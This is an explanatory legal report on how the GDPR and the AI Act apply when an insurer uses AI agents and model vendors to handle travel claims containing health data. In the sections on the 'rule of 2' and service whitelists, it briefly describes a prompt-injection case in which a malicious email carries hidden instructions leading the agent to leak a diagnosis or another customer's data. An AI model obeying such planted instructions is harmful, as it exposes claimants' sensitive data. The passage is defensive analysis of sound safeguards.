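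As a controller, the vendor needs its own legal basis. The AEPD accepts legitimate interests as a basis for the cybersecurity processing that complex digital systems involve, if that processing is necessary and proportionate. This would probably cover the claimant's name and travel dates in an abuse log. It would not be enough for her diagnosis, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. The vendor would also need one of those exceptions, and it is not obvious which one fits.

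### An employee who uses a personal account

Suppose the insurer has not yet introduced an agent. A claims handler uploads the certificate to a consumer AI service through her personal account and asks it to draft the decision.

The insurer is still the controller for the handling of the claim. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors presume that employees who process personal data as part of an organisation's activities do so under its control. The claims handler was doing the insurer's work, though perhaps against its rules, so choosing the software herself does not make her a separate controller. If she used the account to look up her former partner's claims out of curiosity, she would be using the data for her own purposes, and the EDPB would regard her as the controller for that use.

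The vendor's position changes even in the ordinary case. Under a business contract, it would process the certificate on the insurer's instructions, but here it has no agreement with the insurer and provides the service under its consumer terms. Those terms may allow it to store the conversation in the employee's account or train on it, and the vendor is a controller for any such use of its own. It may look like a processor for the drafting itself, but the contract that Article 28 requires does not exist. The insurer has lost control of a medical certificate, possibly without knowing it, and the conversation stays in the employee's account if she leaves the company.

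This is harder to prevent with agents than with chatbots. An employee can connect an agent to her work mailbox, or set one up for a single task and delete it an hour later. The ICO warns that such short-lived "shadow" agents make it difficult for a data protection officer, the person who monitors an organisation's compliance, to keep track of new processing. It suggests that clear limits on how employees may use agents could reduce the risk. An approved business account would also help, since it gives an employee less reason to use a personal one.

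### A private mailbox and a consumer agent

The claimant can use an agent too. Before she writes to the insurer, she connects her private mailbox to a consumer agent and asks it to find every receipt from the trip. The agent reads her friend's messages, the hotel's invoices and perhaps an old email about her mother's operation.

The GDPR does not apply to her own part in this, because the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without it, people would need a legal basis to keep an address book. Recital 18 lists private correspondence and keeping addresses as examples, and limits the exemption to activities with no connection to a professional or commercial one.

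The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a Swedish church volunteer published information about her fellow volunteers on a website. The Court held that this was not a private activity, because an indefinite number of people could see it. In *Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014), a Czech man installed a camera to protect his home after repeated attacks. The exemption did not cover him because the camera also filmed the public street.

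Our claimant stays within the exemption when her agent searches the mailbox and drafts a claim. If the agent posted a public review naming the doctor in Phuket and criticising his treatment, she would probably fall outside the exemption, as Mrs Lindqvist did. She would also lose the exemption for client messages if she used the same mailbox for freelance work.

The household exemption covers an individual customer, not the vendor that runs the agent. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. The vendor provides the agent as part of its own business, so its processing is not a household activity, even if the customer's is.

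It is less clear whether the vendor is a controller or a processor for what it finds in the mailbox. An email provider is not normally the controller for the contents of its users' messages, and a vendor could argue that its agent is just a more capable mail program. Oddly, since the claimant is exempt, that would leave no controller who had to tell the friend about the processing or answer her request for access. The argument is also weak where the vendor decides how long to keep the messages, builds a profile from them or trains on them, because it is then a controller for those uses. The claimant's consent cannot cover her mother's diagnosis, though it may cover her own.

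The AEPD leaves domestic use aside in its February paper, but notes that the law may still have implications there. The ICO says that a personal assistant may need information about third parties its user interacts with, and could accumulate a great deal of personal data. It also thinks most people are unlikely to have the skills to set up safeguards for agents, which leaves more of that work to suppliers. In October 2026 the AEPD nevertheless advised users to set clear limits, avoid permanent authorisations and review the agent's memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

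### How the AI Act's roles differ

The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility among companies, but for different reasons. Fazlioglu (2026) describes it in *EU AI Act* as a product safety law that takes individual rights into account, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. The AI Act therefore assigns responsibility based on who makes an AI system available and who uses it, rather than who decides what happens to personal data.

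Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that puts a system into service under its own name, including for its own use, is also a provider. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The two laws can therefore give the same company very different roles:

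| Company or person | Role under the GDPR | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer that buys a finished agent | Controller | Deployer |
| Insurer that builds its own agent | Controller | Deployer and probably provider |
| Firm that handles claims with its own agent on the insurer's instructions | Processor | Deployer, and provider if it built the agent |
| Model vendor that answers prompts | Processor | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
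| Company whose model the insurer downloads and runs | None for the claim | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Tracing service | Processor | Usually none |
| Claimant with a consumer agent | None, under the household exemption | None, as a non-professional user |

A model vendor's status as a provider under the AI Act does not determine whether it is a controller for the claim, because under Article 2(7) the Act does not affect the GDPR. For the same reason, the insurer is still a controller even if it is only a deployer under the AI Act.

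The AI Act's roles also lead to different duties, many of which apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, but an agent that prepares travel claims appears to fall outside that entry. GDPR duties still apply because the certificate contains personal data. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs from its component suppliers to comply with the Act. This agreement does not replace a data processing agreement.

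The EDPB and the European Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but the timetable has slipped. In November 2025, the head of the EU institutions' own data protection authority expected them early in 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March 2026, a draft for public consultation was due in "the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and that the final version might follow by the end of the year. There was no sign of a published draft by early December 2026.

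The forthcoming guidelines may contain little about the roles in an agent pipeline. An EDPB legal officer told a conference in Dublin that they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Of these topics, accountability is the most likely to include an example about a deployer and its model vendor.

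## What must the deployer do before sending personal data to a model vendor?

The insurer is the controller for the claim, so it must do most of the legal work, and nearly all of that before the first medical certificate reaches the vendor. The AEPD's paper on agents covers most of the steps but does not go through the terms of the vendor contract, which come from the GDPR itself. The law firm Freshfields, in *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR*, knows of no guidance of comparable depth from another European regulator.

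### A legal basis for whatever the agent adds

Using an agent does not always require a new legal basis. In the AEPD's example, the processing stays the same if an agent inside the organisation takes over an employee's work arranging business travel and queries the same services. Our insurer's agent reads the certificate for the same reason a claims handler would, so the insurer can rely on its existing legal basis. For the claimant's ordinary data, that basis is normally her insurance contract. Her friend and the doctor in Phuket are probably not parties to the contract, so the insurer would usually rely on legitimate interests for their data.

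An agent that searches its memory may reread last year's dengue case each time a new customer writes in, which a human claims handler does not do. The AEPD wants the deployer to consider whether it may lawfully use past customers' data in every later run. Any additional processing of this kind needs its own legal basis.

The insurer also needs an exception under Article 9 because the certificate contains health data, and performing a contract is not one of the exceptions. The insurer could ask for the claimant's explicit consent, which she may withdraw at any time, or argue that it needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. Some countries have a specific rule for insurers, such as Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which allows them to process health data where necessary and proportionate for an insurance policy. The exception that covers the insurer's own reading of the certificate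 also covers the vendor's work, as long as the vendor does nothing else with the certificate.

These stricter rules can extend to the rest of the prompt. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cite a Court of Justice ruling that a mixed dataset counts as special category data if its parts cannot be processed separately. If the framework always sends the certificate, the policy and the flight booking as one block, the insurer should treat the whole block as health data.

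An agent may also produce health data that nobody gave it. A model might use three earlier claims and the name of a clinic to infer that a customer has a chronic illness. The law firm Lewis Silkin, summarising the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, notes that such inferences, even accidental ones, need both a legal basis and an Article 9 condition. The firm advises organisations to build in technical measures that prevent them.

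### Checking the vendor and signing the contract

Under Article 28(1), the insurer may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will meet the GDPR's requirements. Recital 81 lists expert knowledge, reliability and resources as relevant factors. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, the controller should examine documents such as security policies and external audit reports, and repeat the check from time to time. Certification can help show that a vendor's guarantees are sufficient, but it is not enough on its own.

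If the processing could seriously affect people, the AEPD wants evidence beyond the formal requirements, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported. The insurer could run its agent on invented claims and look for the certificate in the vendor's logs, traces and stored sessions. It should also ask how the vendor trained the model, since unlawful training can affect whether customers may use the model.

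Article 28(3) then requires a written contract, which may be electronic. It must state the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the categories of people concerned. The EDPB expects these descriptions to be specific. A contract for the claims agent should therefore mention health data and list claimants, their companions, doctors and staff. "Customer data" would not be enough. The contract must also include eight terms:

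1. The vendor processes the data only on the insurer's documented instructions, including for transfers outside the EU. If EU or national law obliges it to do something else, it must tell the insurer first, unless that law forbids the warning. With an agent, the instructions would include the account settings as well as the contract.
2. Everyone whom the vendor authorises to handle the data has a duty of confidentiality. This applies, for instance, to an engineer who opens a trace to investigate a fault.
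3. The vendor takes the security measures that Article 32 requires, at a level that suits medical records.
4. The vendor follows Article 28's conditions for engaging sub-processors, including the insurer's authorisation.
5. The vendor helps the insurer respond when people exercise their rights, for example when the claimant asks for a copy of her data.
6. The vendor helps the insurer with security, breach notifications and impact assessments. The insurer cannot assess the risk of an abuse log, for example, if the vendor will not explain who reads it.
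7. When the service ends, the vendor deletes or returns the data, as the insurer chooses, and erases remaining copies unless the law requires it to keep them.
8. The vendor gives the insurer the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allows audits and inspections.

The seventh term applies only at the end of the service. An insurer that uses the same vendor for ten years needs separate limits on how long logs, sessions and memory may be kept.

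The vendor must also warn the insurer immediately if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law. This duty made more sense when a payroll clerk might notice something odd in a client's letter. A vendor whose servers answer requests automatically will rarely notice that a request contains a certificate it should not have received, so the insurer cannot rely on a warning.

The AEPD expects the deployer to check a supplier's terms when it designs the system and throughout the system's use, noting that online suppliers often change their terms unilaterally and sometimes alter the service itself without notice. It suggests that an agent could help by monitoring suppliers' contracts for changes.

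### Telling people where their data go

Article 13 applies to data that the insurer collects from the person concerned. When the claimant sends her email, the insurer must already have a notice covering who will receive her data, how long the insurer will keep it and whether it will be transferred outside the EU. The notice must also mention any decision based solely on automated processing. The insurer avoids such decisions as long as the claims handler really reviews the draft before approving it.

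The GDPR lets the insurer list either the recipients or their categories, but the AEPD says the deployer must name the recipients that the agent adds. It also says the notice should reflect any change in storage periods. Employees who use the agent need the same information, because the vendor receives their data too.

Article 14 applies to the friend and the doctor because their data come from someone else. The insurer normally has up to a month to inform them, but if it plans to disclose the data to another recipient, it must inform them no later than the first disclosure. The GDPR's definition of a recipient is wide enough to include a processor, so on a literal reading the deadline passes when the framework sends the first prompt, within seconds of the email's arrival.

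An insurer could not write to the friend that quickly and may not have her address. Article 14(5) makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public. A sensible minimum would be a notice on the insurer's website that covers travel companions and doctors and mentions the model vendor. The insurer could also ask claimants to pass the notice on.

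### Records and the impact assessment

Article 30 of the GDPR requires the insurer to keep a record of its processing activities. The AEPD says a controller that replaces traditional means with an agent must update this record. The insurer would check whether the agent has changed the categories of data, the recipients, the transfers abroad, the storage periods or the security measures. The GDPR sets only the minimum contents of the record, so the insurer can add details that are useful when an agent is involved, such as which tools the agent may call and where it stores its memory.

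A data protection impact assessment takes more work. Article 35 requires one before any processing likely to create a high risk for people, such as large-scale processing of special category data. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the insurer must consult its regulator before starting the processing.

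The AEPD does not think every agent needs an assessment, even though the technology is new. The same agent might need one for some tasks and not for others. An insurer that feeds thousands of medical certificates a year into an agent almost certainly needs one, while an agent that books its meeting rooms probably does not. If the insurer assessed its claims process before it had an agent, it has to review that assessment.

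For a first look at the risks, the AEPD recommends the "rule of 2", which comes from browser security. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of these three things without human supervision: read input from untrusted sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically.

A person approves our claims agent's decision before the agent emails the claimant, but the agent queries the airline earlier, without approval. Anyone can email the insurer, and the agent has the customer's file open when it contacts the airline. A malicious email could contain hidden instructions to put the diagnosis, or another customer's details, into the query. The insurer could have an employee approve each query. It would be easier to fix the query's format so that it can carry only a name and a booking reference, but this falls short of the strict rule. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security,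 so an agent that meets it may still process too much data.

### Sending less

Article 5(1)(c) limits processing to the data necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether one of its employees is on the guest list for an event. The organisation could download the list and search it, which means processing every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser whether that employee is on it. It might even be able to use cryptographic methods to check without exposing anyone's data. The AEPD points out that the choice is the same whether a person or an agent does the task, and depends on how the organisation designs the task and what instructions it gives.

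The insurer faces the same choice with the airline. To check a missed flight, the agent could retrieve the whole booking, including both travellers' passport numbers, seats and meal requests, or it could ask whether the claimant boarded and get back a yes or no.

Minimisation also applies to each step. In the AEPD's example, an agent that corrects the grammar of an email does not need the recipient's name, and when it sends the email, it needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. The claim could be split up in a similar way:

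| Step | Data the model needs | Data it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the claimant was unfit to fly | Medical certificate, travel dates | Bank details, earlier claims |
| Check the missed flight | Answer from the airline | Certificate, friend's booking |
| Calculate the payment | Policy terms, receipts, confirmed dates | Diagnosis, doctor's name |
| Write to the claimant | Name, decision, amount | Certificate, receipts |

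A single long conversation defeats this plan because it resends its history at every step. The insurer can instead start a new conversation for each step and pass on only the result, such as "unfit to fly from 3 to 9 March". With less context, the model may miss a contradiction between the certificate and the receipts, so the insurer should test whether accuracy suffers.

Several settings help to enforce these limits:

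- Tool permissions. Lewis Silkin recommends "least privilege", which means access only to the data a task needs, and wants the system's architecture to enforce it. The claims agent might be able to open the file it is working on, but not search the whole customer database. An instruction in the prompt to leave other files alone is weaker, because the model may not follow it.
- Filters. Software between the framework and the vendor can remove fields such as bank details before a prompt leaves the insurer. The AEPD suggests that small language models could look for personal data in free text at this point. If the insurer runs such a model itself, the filtering does not add another recipient.
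- Separate memory. The AEPD recommends dividing memory by purpose, by case or by user. Notes from medical claims would then be out of reach when the agent handles lost luggage. The insurer can also switch off lasting memory for sensitive steps, which the AEPD distinguishes from telling the model to disregard what it has stored.
- Short retention. Each component should have its own deletion period. When several processes share a model, the AEPD advises against keeping prompts and answers at the model's level. The insurer can keep the log it needs in its own claims system, under its own rules.

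### Do codes in place of names take the data outside the GDPR?

The insurer could go further and replace the claimant's name with a code such as "C-4417" before it sends the prompt. It would keep the key on its own servers and put the name back when the answer returns. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. If the vendor cannot tell who C-4417 is, one might argue that it receives no personal data and that much of the paperwork is unnecessary.

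The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, which led to five complaints. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, found a breach. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

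Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), coded data remain personal data for whoever holds the key. They may not be personal data for a recipient, but only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The Court thus rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal data for everyone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets those rules in line with the GDPR.

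The SRB still lost on the point that matters most for privacy notices, the duty to name recipients. According to *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court's press release, this duty depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data. The SRB knew who the shareholders were, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Our insurer must likewise tell the claimant about the model vendor, even if every prompt contains codes. Under the judgment, the validity of consent also depends in part on whether people received this information beforehand. If the insurer relies on explicit consent for the diagnosis and its notice is incomplete, it could therefore lose the Article 9 exception as well.

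The EDPB thinks the vendor cannot avoid a processor's duties. Under its draft guidelines on anonymisation, when a company processes data on a controller's behalf, the controller's viewpoint determines whether the data are personal for both. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too, and the agency is a processor. Otherwise, the EDPB argues, controllers could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. On this view, coded prompts remain personal data for the model vendor, and the insurer still needs the Article 28 contract.

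The Court did not say this outright. The EDPS had argued that Deloitte was not a controller and was bound by a contract with the SRB, yet the Court considered what Deloitte itself could identify. But it also referred to processing under Deloitte's own control, which does not describe a processor very well. The EDPB's reading fits the purpose of Article 28 better, but a court could disagree. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Until the law is clearer, an insurer would be unwise to go without the contract.

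When the vendor acts as a controller, for instance in enforcing its usage policy, it matters whether the vendor itself could identify the claimant. A medical letter makes this fairly easy. Even without her name, the certificate may show her age, her nationality, the clinic, the dates of her stay and a rare diagnosis. The email adds a missed flight and a hotel. Each detail fits many people, but perhaps only one passenger missed that flight because of dengue fever. The EDPB warns that the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. A scanned certificate is harder to redact, since a name may also appear in a stamp, a barcode or a handwritten note. The doctor also remains identifiable unless the insurer removes his name and signature.

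A vendor's promise not to identify anyone helps only a little. The EDPB accepts a contractual ban only as a supplement to technical measures and does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier by gathering scattered information.

The pipeline's design can also undo the coding. The airline cannot look up C-4417, so the framework has to restore the real name before it sends the query. If the insurer runs the framework, it can restore the name on its own servers and remove it from the airline's reply before the next model call. If the vendor hosts the framework, the vendor may receive both the code and the name.

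Replacing names with codes is still worthwhile. The GDPR lists this practice, pseudonymisation, among its security measures, and a leaked log does less harm to the claimant if it contains codes instead of names. But the insurer should not expect pseudonymisation to take the vendor outside the GDPR.

Legislation may still change the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and it must do so before negotiations with the Council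 can begin.

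## What rules govern sub-processors and transfers abroad?

The insurer's contract with its model vendor rarely names everyone who will handle the medical certificate. The vendor may rent servers from a cloud company or hire a contractor to review flagged prompts, and some of these companies may be outside the EU. Article 28 of the GDPR governs which companies a processor may bring in, and Chapter V governs whether the data may leave the EU. Both apply when a sub-processor is in Virginia, but usually only Article 28 applies when it is in Frankfurt.

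### Authorising a sub-processor

Under Article 28(2), a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. This authorisation can be specific or general.

A specific authorisation names the company and its task. The insurer might approve one cloud host for storing session data, and the vendor would have to ask again before using another. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, the vendor must treat a request as refused if the insurer does not answer within the agreed time.

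Under a general authorisation, the insurer accepts in advance that the vendor will use sub-processors. The vendor must announce each planned addition or replacement early enough for the insurer to object, and can treat silence as approval. This suits large vendors because waiting for thousands of customers to reply would be impractical. The EDPB expects the vendor to draw customers' attention to the change, so updating a list on a website is not enough. The GDPR has no rule for what happens after an objection. Unless the contract provides an alternative, the insurer may have to stop using the service.

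Article 28(4) requires the vendor to impose the same data protection obligations on its sub-processor by contract. The EDPB does not require identical wording, as long as the protection is the same in substance. If the vendor has promised to delete prompts after 30 days, its cloud host cannot keep backups of them for a year. The same rule applies to each further sub-processor, and the vendor remains liable to the insurer if its sub-processor fails to meet these obligations.

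### What the insurer must know about each company

The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) responds to a question from Denmark's regulator about how far down this chain a controller's duties extend. According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, the controller must have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, along with a description of the processing that makes clear who is responsible for what.

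BDK Advokati's *EDPB Opinion 22/2024* bases this duty on the controller's power over the essential means of processing, including who receives the data. Processors should provide the details without being asked. If a start-up hosts the insurer's agent and buys model calls from Anthropic, which rents servers from a cloud company, the insurer must be able to name all three companies.

The insurer must also check that each sub-processor offers sufficient guarantees. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that this duty applies whatever the risk, but the risk may affect how thorough the check must be. A company that reads medical certificates deserves much more scrutiny than one that stores the insurer's meeting schedule. The insurer can start with the information its vendor provides and ask for more if something is missing or looks wrong. It does not have to collect every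 contract between the companies in the chain. According to a commentary on Mondaq, it should decide case by case whether it needs to read them to demonstrate compliance.

According to another commentary on Mondaq, the EDPB expects periodic reviews here too and wants the controller to keep the final decision on using a sub-processor.

HSF Kramer sees significant additional burdens for controllers in these requirements. A small insurer cannot inspect a global cloud company's data centres and will mostly have to rely on documents and audit reports. But the duty to know the sub-processors' names is reasonable, because without them the insurer cannot tell a customer where her certificate went. The opinion does not bind courts, but regulators are likely to follow it because a regulator that departs from it can be drawn into the EDPB's dispute procedure.

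### Tools the agent chooses while it runs

These rules suit suppliers that change every few months or years, but an agent can bring in a new company in the middle of a claim. The AEPD lists the arrival of additional parties first among the issues that agents may create.

Suppose the certificate is in Thai and the insurer's usual translation service is unavailable. The framework lets the model search a public directory of tools, and the model selects another translation service. The certificate goes to that service within seconds, and nobody at the insurer knows the name of the company that runs it.

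The legal problem depends on who connected the tool:

- If another company hosts the framework and calls the translation service through its own account, the service is that host's sub-processor. The host has broken Article 28(2) unless the insurer authorised it.
- If the insurer runs the framework itself, the translation service works directly for the insurer. The insurer then has a processor that it never checked, probably without the contract that Article 28(3) requires.
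- If the translation service keeps the text for its own business, the insurer also needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for disclosing health data to another controller.

A host would have a weak argument that the insurer gave a general authorisation for every tool by switching on open tool selection. Even under a general authorisation, the host must announce a new sub-processor in advance, and the insurer cannot object to a choice that the software makes and carries out within seconds. The insurer also could not have the sub-processor's name and contact person ready, as Opinion 22/2024 requires. A contract clause approving "any tool the agent finds useful" would have the same problems.

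### Fixed lists of permitted services

The AEPD recommends service catalogues and whitelists, which list the services an agent may call. The insurer's list might contain one translation service, the airlines it deals with and a currency service. The framework should enforce the list in code, so that it blocks calls to any other service even if a malicious email leads the model to request one.

Such a list fits Article 28 well because, before adding a company, the insurer can check it, sign a contract with it, find out where it processes data and name it in the privacy notice. A person decides on each addition, and the insurer can show a regulator when and why that decision was made.

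But a list only controls which services the agent contacts directly. A web browser, a model router or another company's agent may be a single entry on the list and still pass data to dozens of recipients, so the insurer also has to restrict which websites, model vendors or further tools these services can reach. Even opening a web page can disclose data, because the page's address may contain the claimant's name or diagnosis. The list should therefore also state what data each service may receive. For example, the translation service needs the text of the certificate, while the currency service needs only a date and an amount.

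A fixed list also makes the agent less capable. A clinic in Phuket might confirm its certificates only through its own website, which the insurer has never approved. The agent can then stop and ask a claims handler, who either checks the certificate herself or has the site added to the list. This may delay the claim by a day, which is acceptable in claims handling because most cases need the same few services. A fixed list may be too restrictive for an agent that does open-ended research on the web, and the better solution there is not to give the agent access to personal data.

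Lists also go out of date, because the company behind a listed service can switch to a different model vendor without changing the service's name or price.

### Claude in Microsoft Copilot

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software, such as Word, Excel and Outlook, and customers can also build agents with it. An insurer that uses Copilot to prepare claims has its main contract with Microsoft. Between September 2025 and December 2026, Microsoft repeatedly changed the terms on which Anthropic's Claude models could receive the insurer's data.

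In September 2025, Microsoft offered Claude in some Copilot features to customers that opted in. Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement applied, according to Microsoft's later notice to administrators, *Coming Soon*. Microsoft warned at the time that its own data processing agreement (the Data Protection Addendum), its audit requirements and its commitments on where data stay did not apply to Claude, as quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). An insurer that opted in was thus using Anthropic as a separate processor inside a Microsoft product.

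On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became Microsoft's sub-processor. According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft's own contract terms then covered Claude, and the earlier option was being retired. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA: Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). European customers that had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again. Microsoft also excluded Claude from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. An EU insurer that enabled Claude was therefore covered by Microsoft's contract terms, but not by its commitment to process the data in Europe.

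In spring 2026 Microsoft added a second setting for its office applications only. Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* said that Claude would be on by default in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK, with Word to follow in the summer. The processing still took place outside the EU Data Boundary. In its documentation, Microsoft confirms this default for customers that joined after 25 March 2026 and tells older customers to check their own. It also says that the last way to use Claude under the old, separate terms ended on 1 May. An insurer that had deliberately left the general setting off could still have Claude processing its spreadsheets, unless someone had noticed the new setting and turned it off.

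In November, Lamanna (2026) announced on Microsoft's behalf, in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, that processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. He still described the general setting as off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would switch Claude on for these customers on 9 December unless an administrator had explicitly disabled it. Microsoft will also remove the option of allowing Claude only in the office applications.

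In early December 2026, the general setting is therefore still off by default in the EU and EFTA, but only for a few more days. An insurer that accepts the new default should check that its processing has moved inside the boundary before relying on it, because Microsoft has promised the move only by the end of the month. UK customers get the same default on the same day, but their processing will not move. The boundary does not cover the UK, and Anthropic processes their data in the United States, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

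Models for which Anthropic requires 30 days of retention, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are an exception throughout. Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it keeps these models' prompts and outputs for safety purposes, on every platform. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the model provider controls how this data is stored and that Anthropic's own terms apply. For these models, Microsoft calls Anthropic an "independent data processor" rather than its sub-processor. The models are off by default everywhere, and the December change does not affect them.

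An employee who picks a different Claude model in Copilot may therefore change which contract applies and whether Anthropic keeps a copy of the prompts. If Anthropic decides to keep them for its own safety work, it is probably a controller rather than a processor for that use, as with abuse monitoring.

Which company runs a model also matters, regardless of who developed it. Copilot's OpenAI models run by default on servers that Microsoft operates. Berry (2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI as a sub-processor for some Copilot services, so requests can now also go to OpenAI's own infrastructure. An insurer that approved the use of OpenAI's models in 2025 did not necessarily approve OpenAI as a recipient of personal data.

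Microsoft gives customers a fairly practical way to object. It publishes a list of its sub-processors, lets customers subscribe to changes, and provides a switch for Anthropic, so an insurer can refuse Anthropic and keep Copilot. The weak point is that a general authorisation lets Microsoft treat silence as approval by default, even though the decision still belongs to the insurer under Opinion 22/2024. An insurer whose administrator missed the notice would find it hard to show that it had made any decision. Directions on Microsoft (2026) advised customers with concerns to switch Anthropic off until they had answers.

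### The legal routes for sending data abroad

Under the EDPB's guidelines on transfers, finalised in 2023, a transfer occurs when a company subject to the GDPR sends personal data to a separate company in a third country, or gives that company access to it. A third country is one outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Chapter V of the GDPR then requires a legal route for the transfer, in addition to the legal basis for the processing.

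The simplest route is an adequacy decision under Article 45. As Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains, the European Commission adopts one when it finds that a country or sector offers an "essentially equivalent" level of protection. The insurer can then send data there without further authorisation. Switzerland, the UK and Japan have such decisions, but Thailand does not.

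Without an adequacy decision, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, a text that the Commission issued in 2021 and that the parties may supplement but not weaken. It has four modules, and the right one depends on the roles of the sender and the recipient:

| Module | Sender and recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller to controller | The insurer asks an airline in Bangkok to confirm a missed flight |
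| 2 | Controller to processor | The insurer sends prompts directly to a model vendor in the United States |
| 3 | Processor to processor | A framework host in Berlin sends the insurer's prompts to a US model vendor |
| 4 | Processor to controller | A framework host in Berlin returns results to a Thai insurer that it works for |

An agent pipeline may need several modules of the standard contractual clauses for one insurance claim. If the insurer has a contract with a model vendor's Irish subsidiary, the transfer happens when the subsidiary passes the prompt to its US parent, under module 3, not when the insurer sends it to Dublin. Modules 2 and 3 contain the terms that Article 28 requires, so the parties do not need a separate data processing agreement for the same work. The Commission wrote the 2021 clauses for recipients that the GDPR does not cover directly. In 2024 it announced plans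 for another set for recipients that the GDPR does cover directly, which may include a US vendor serving people in the EU.

The clauses bind the companies that sign them, but not foreign governments. The sender must therefore carry out a transfer impact assessment, which examines whether the recipient's national law would prevent it from complying with the clauses. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch lists this assessment among the checks that Opinion 22/2024 requires for the processing chain. The insurer can leave much of the work to its vendor, but it should be able to show a regulator the result.

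If the foreign law is a problem, the sender must add safeguards or stop the transfer. Encryption, the usual safeguard, helps little here. It protects the certificate in transit, but the vendor's servers must decrypt it before the model can process it. In its 2021 recommendations on such safeguards, the EDPB could not identify an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud service needs readable data and the foreign authorities' powers of access go too far.

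Article 49 also allows some transfers without either route, such as those necessary for a contract with the data subject. A single query to the airline in Bangkok might qualify. The exception is meant for occasional transfers, so it would not cover an agent that sends every claim to a US vendor.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework after *Latombe*

The adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have certified to the US Department of Commerce that they will follow the principles of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The insurer has to check that the company receiving the data is on the department's list.

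The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is the third of its kind. The Court of Justice annulled the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards of privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The Commission adopted the current decision in 2023, after the US government limited its agencies' access to data and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints.

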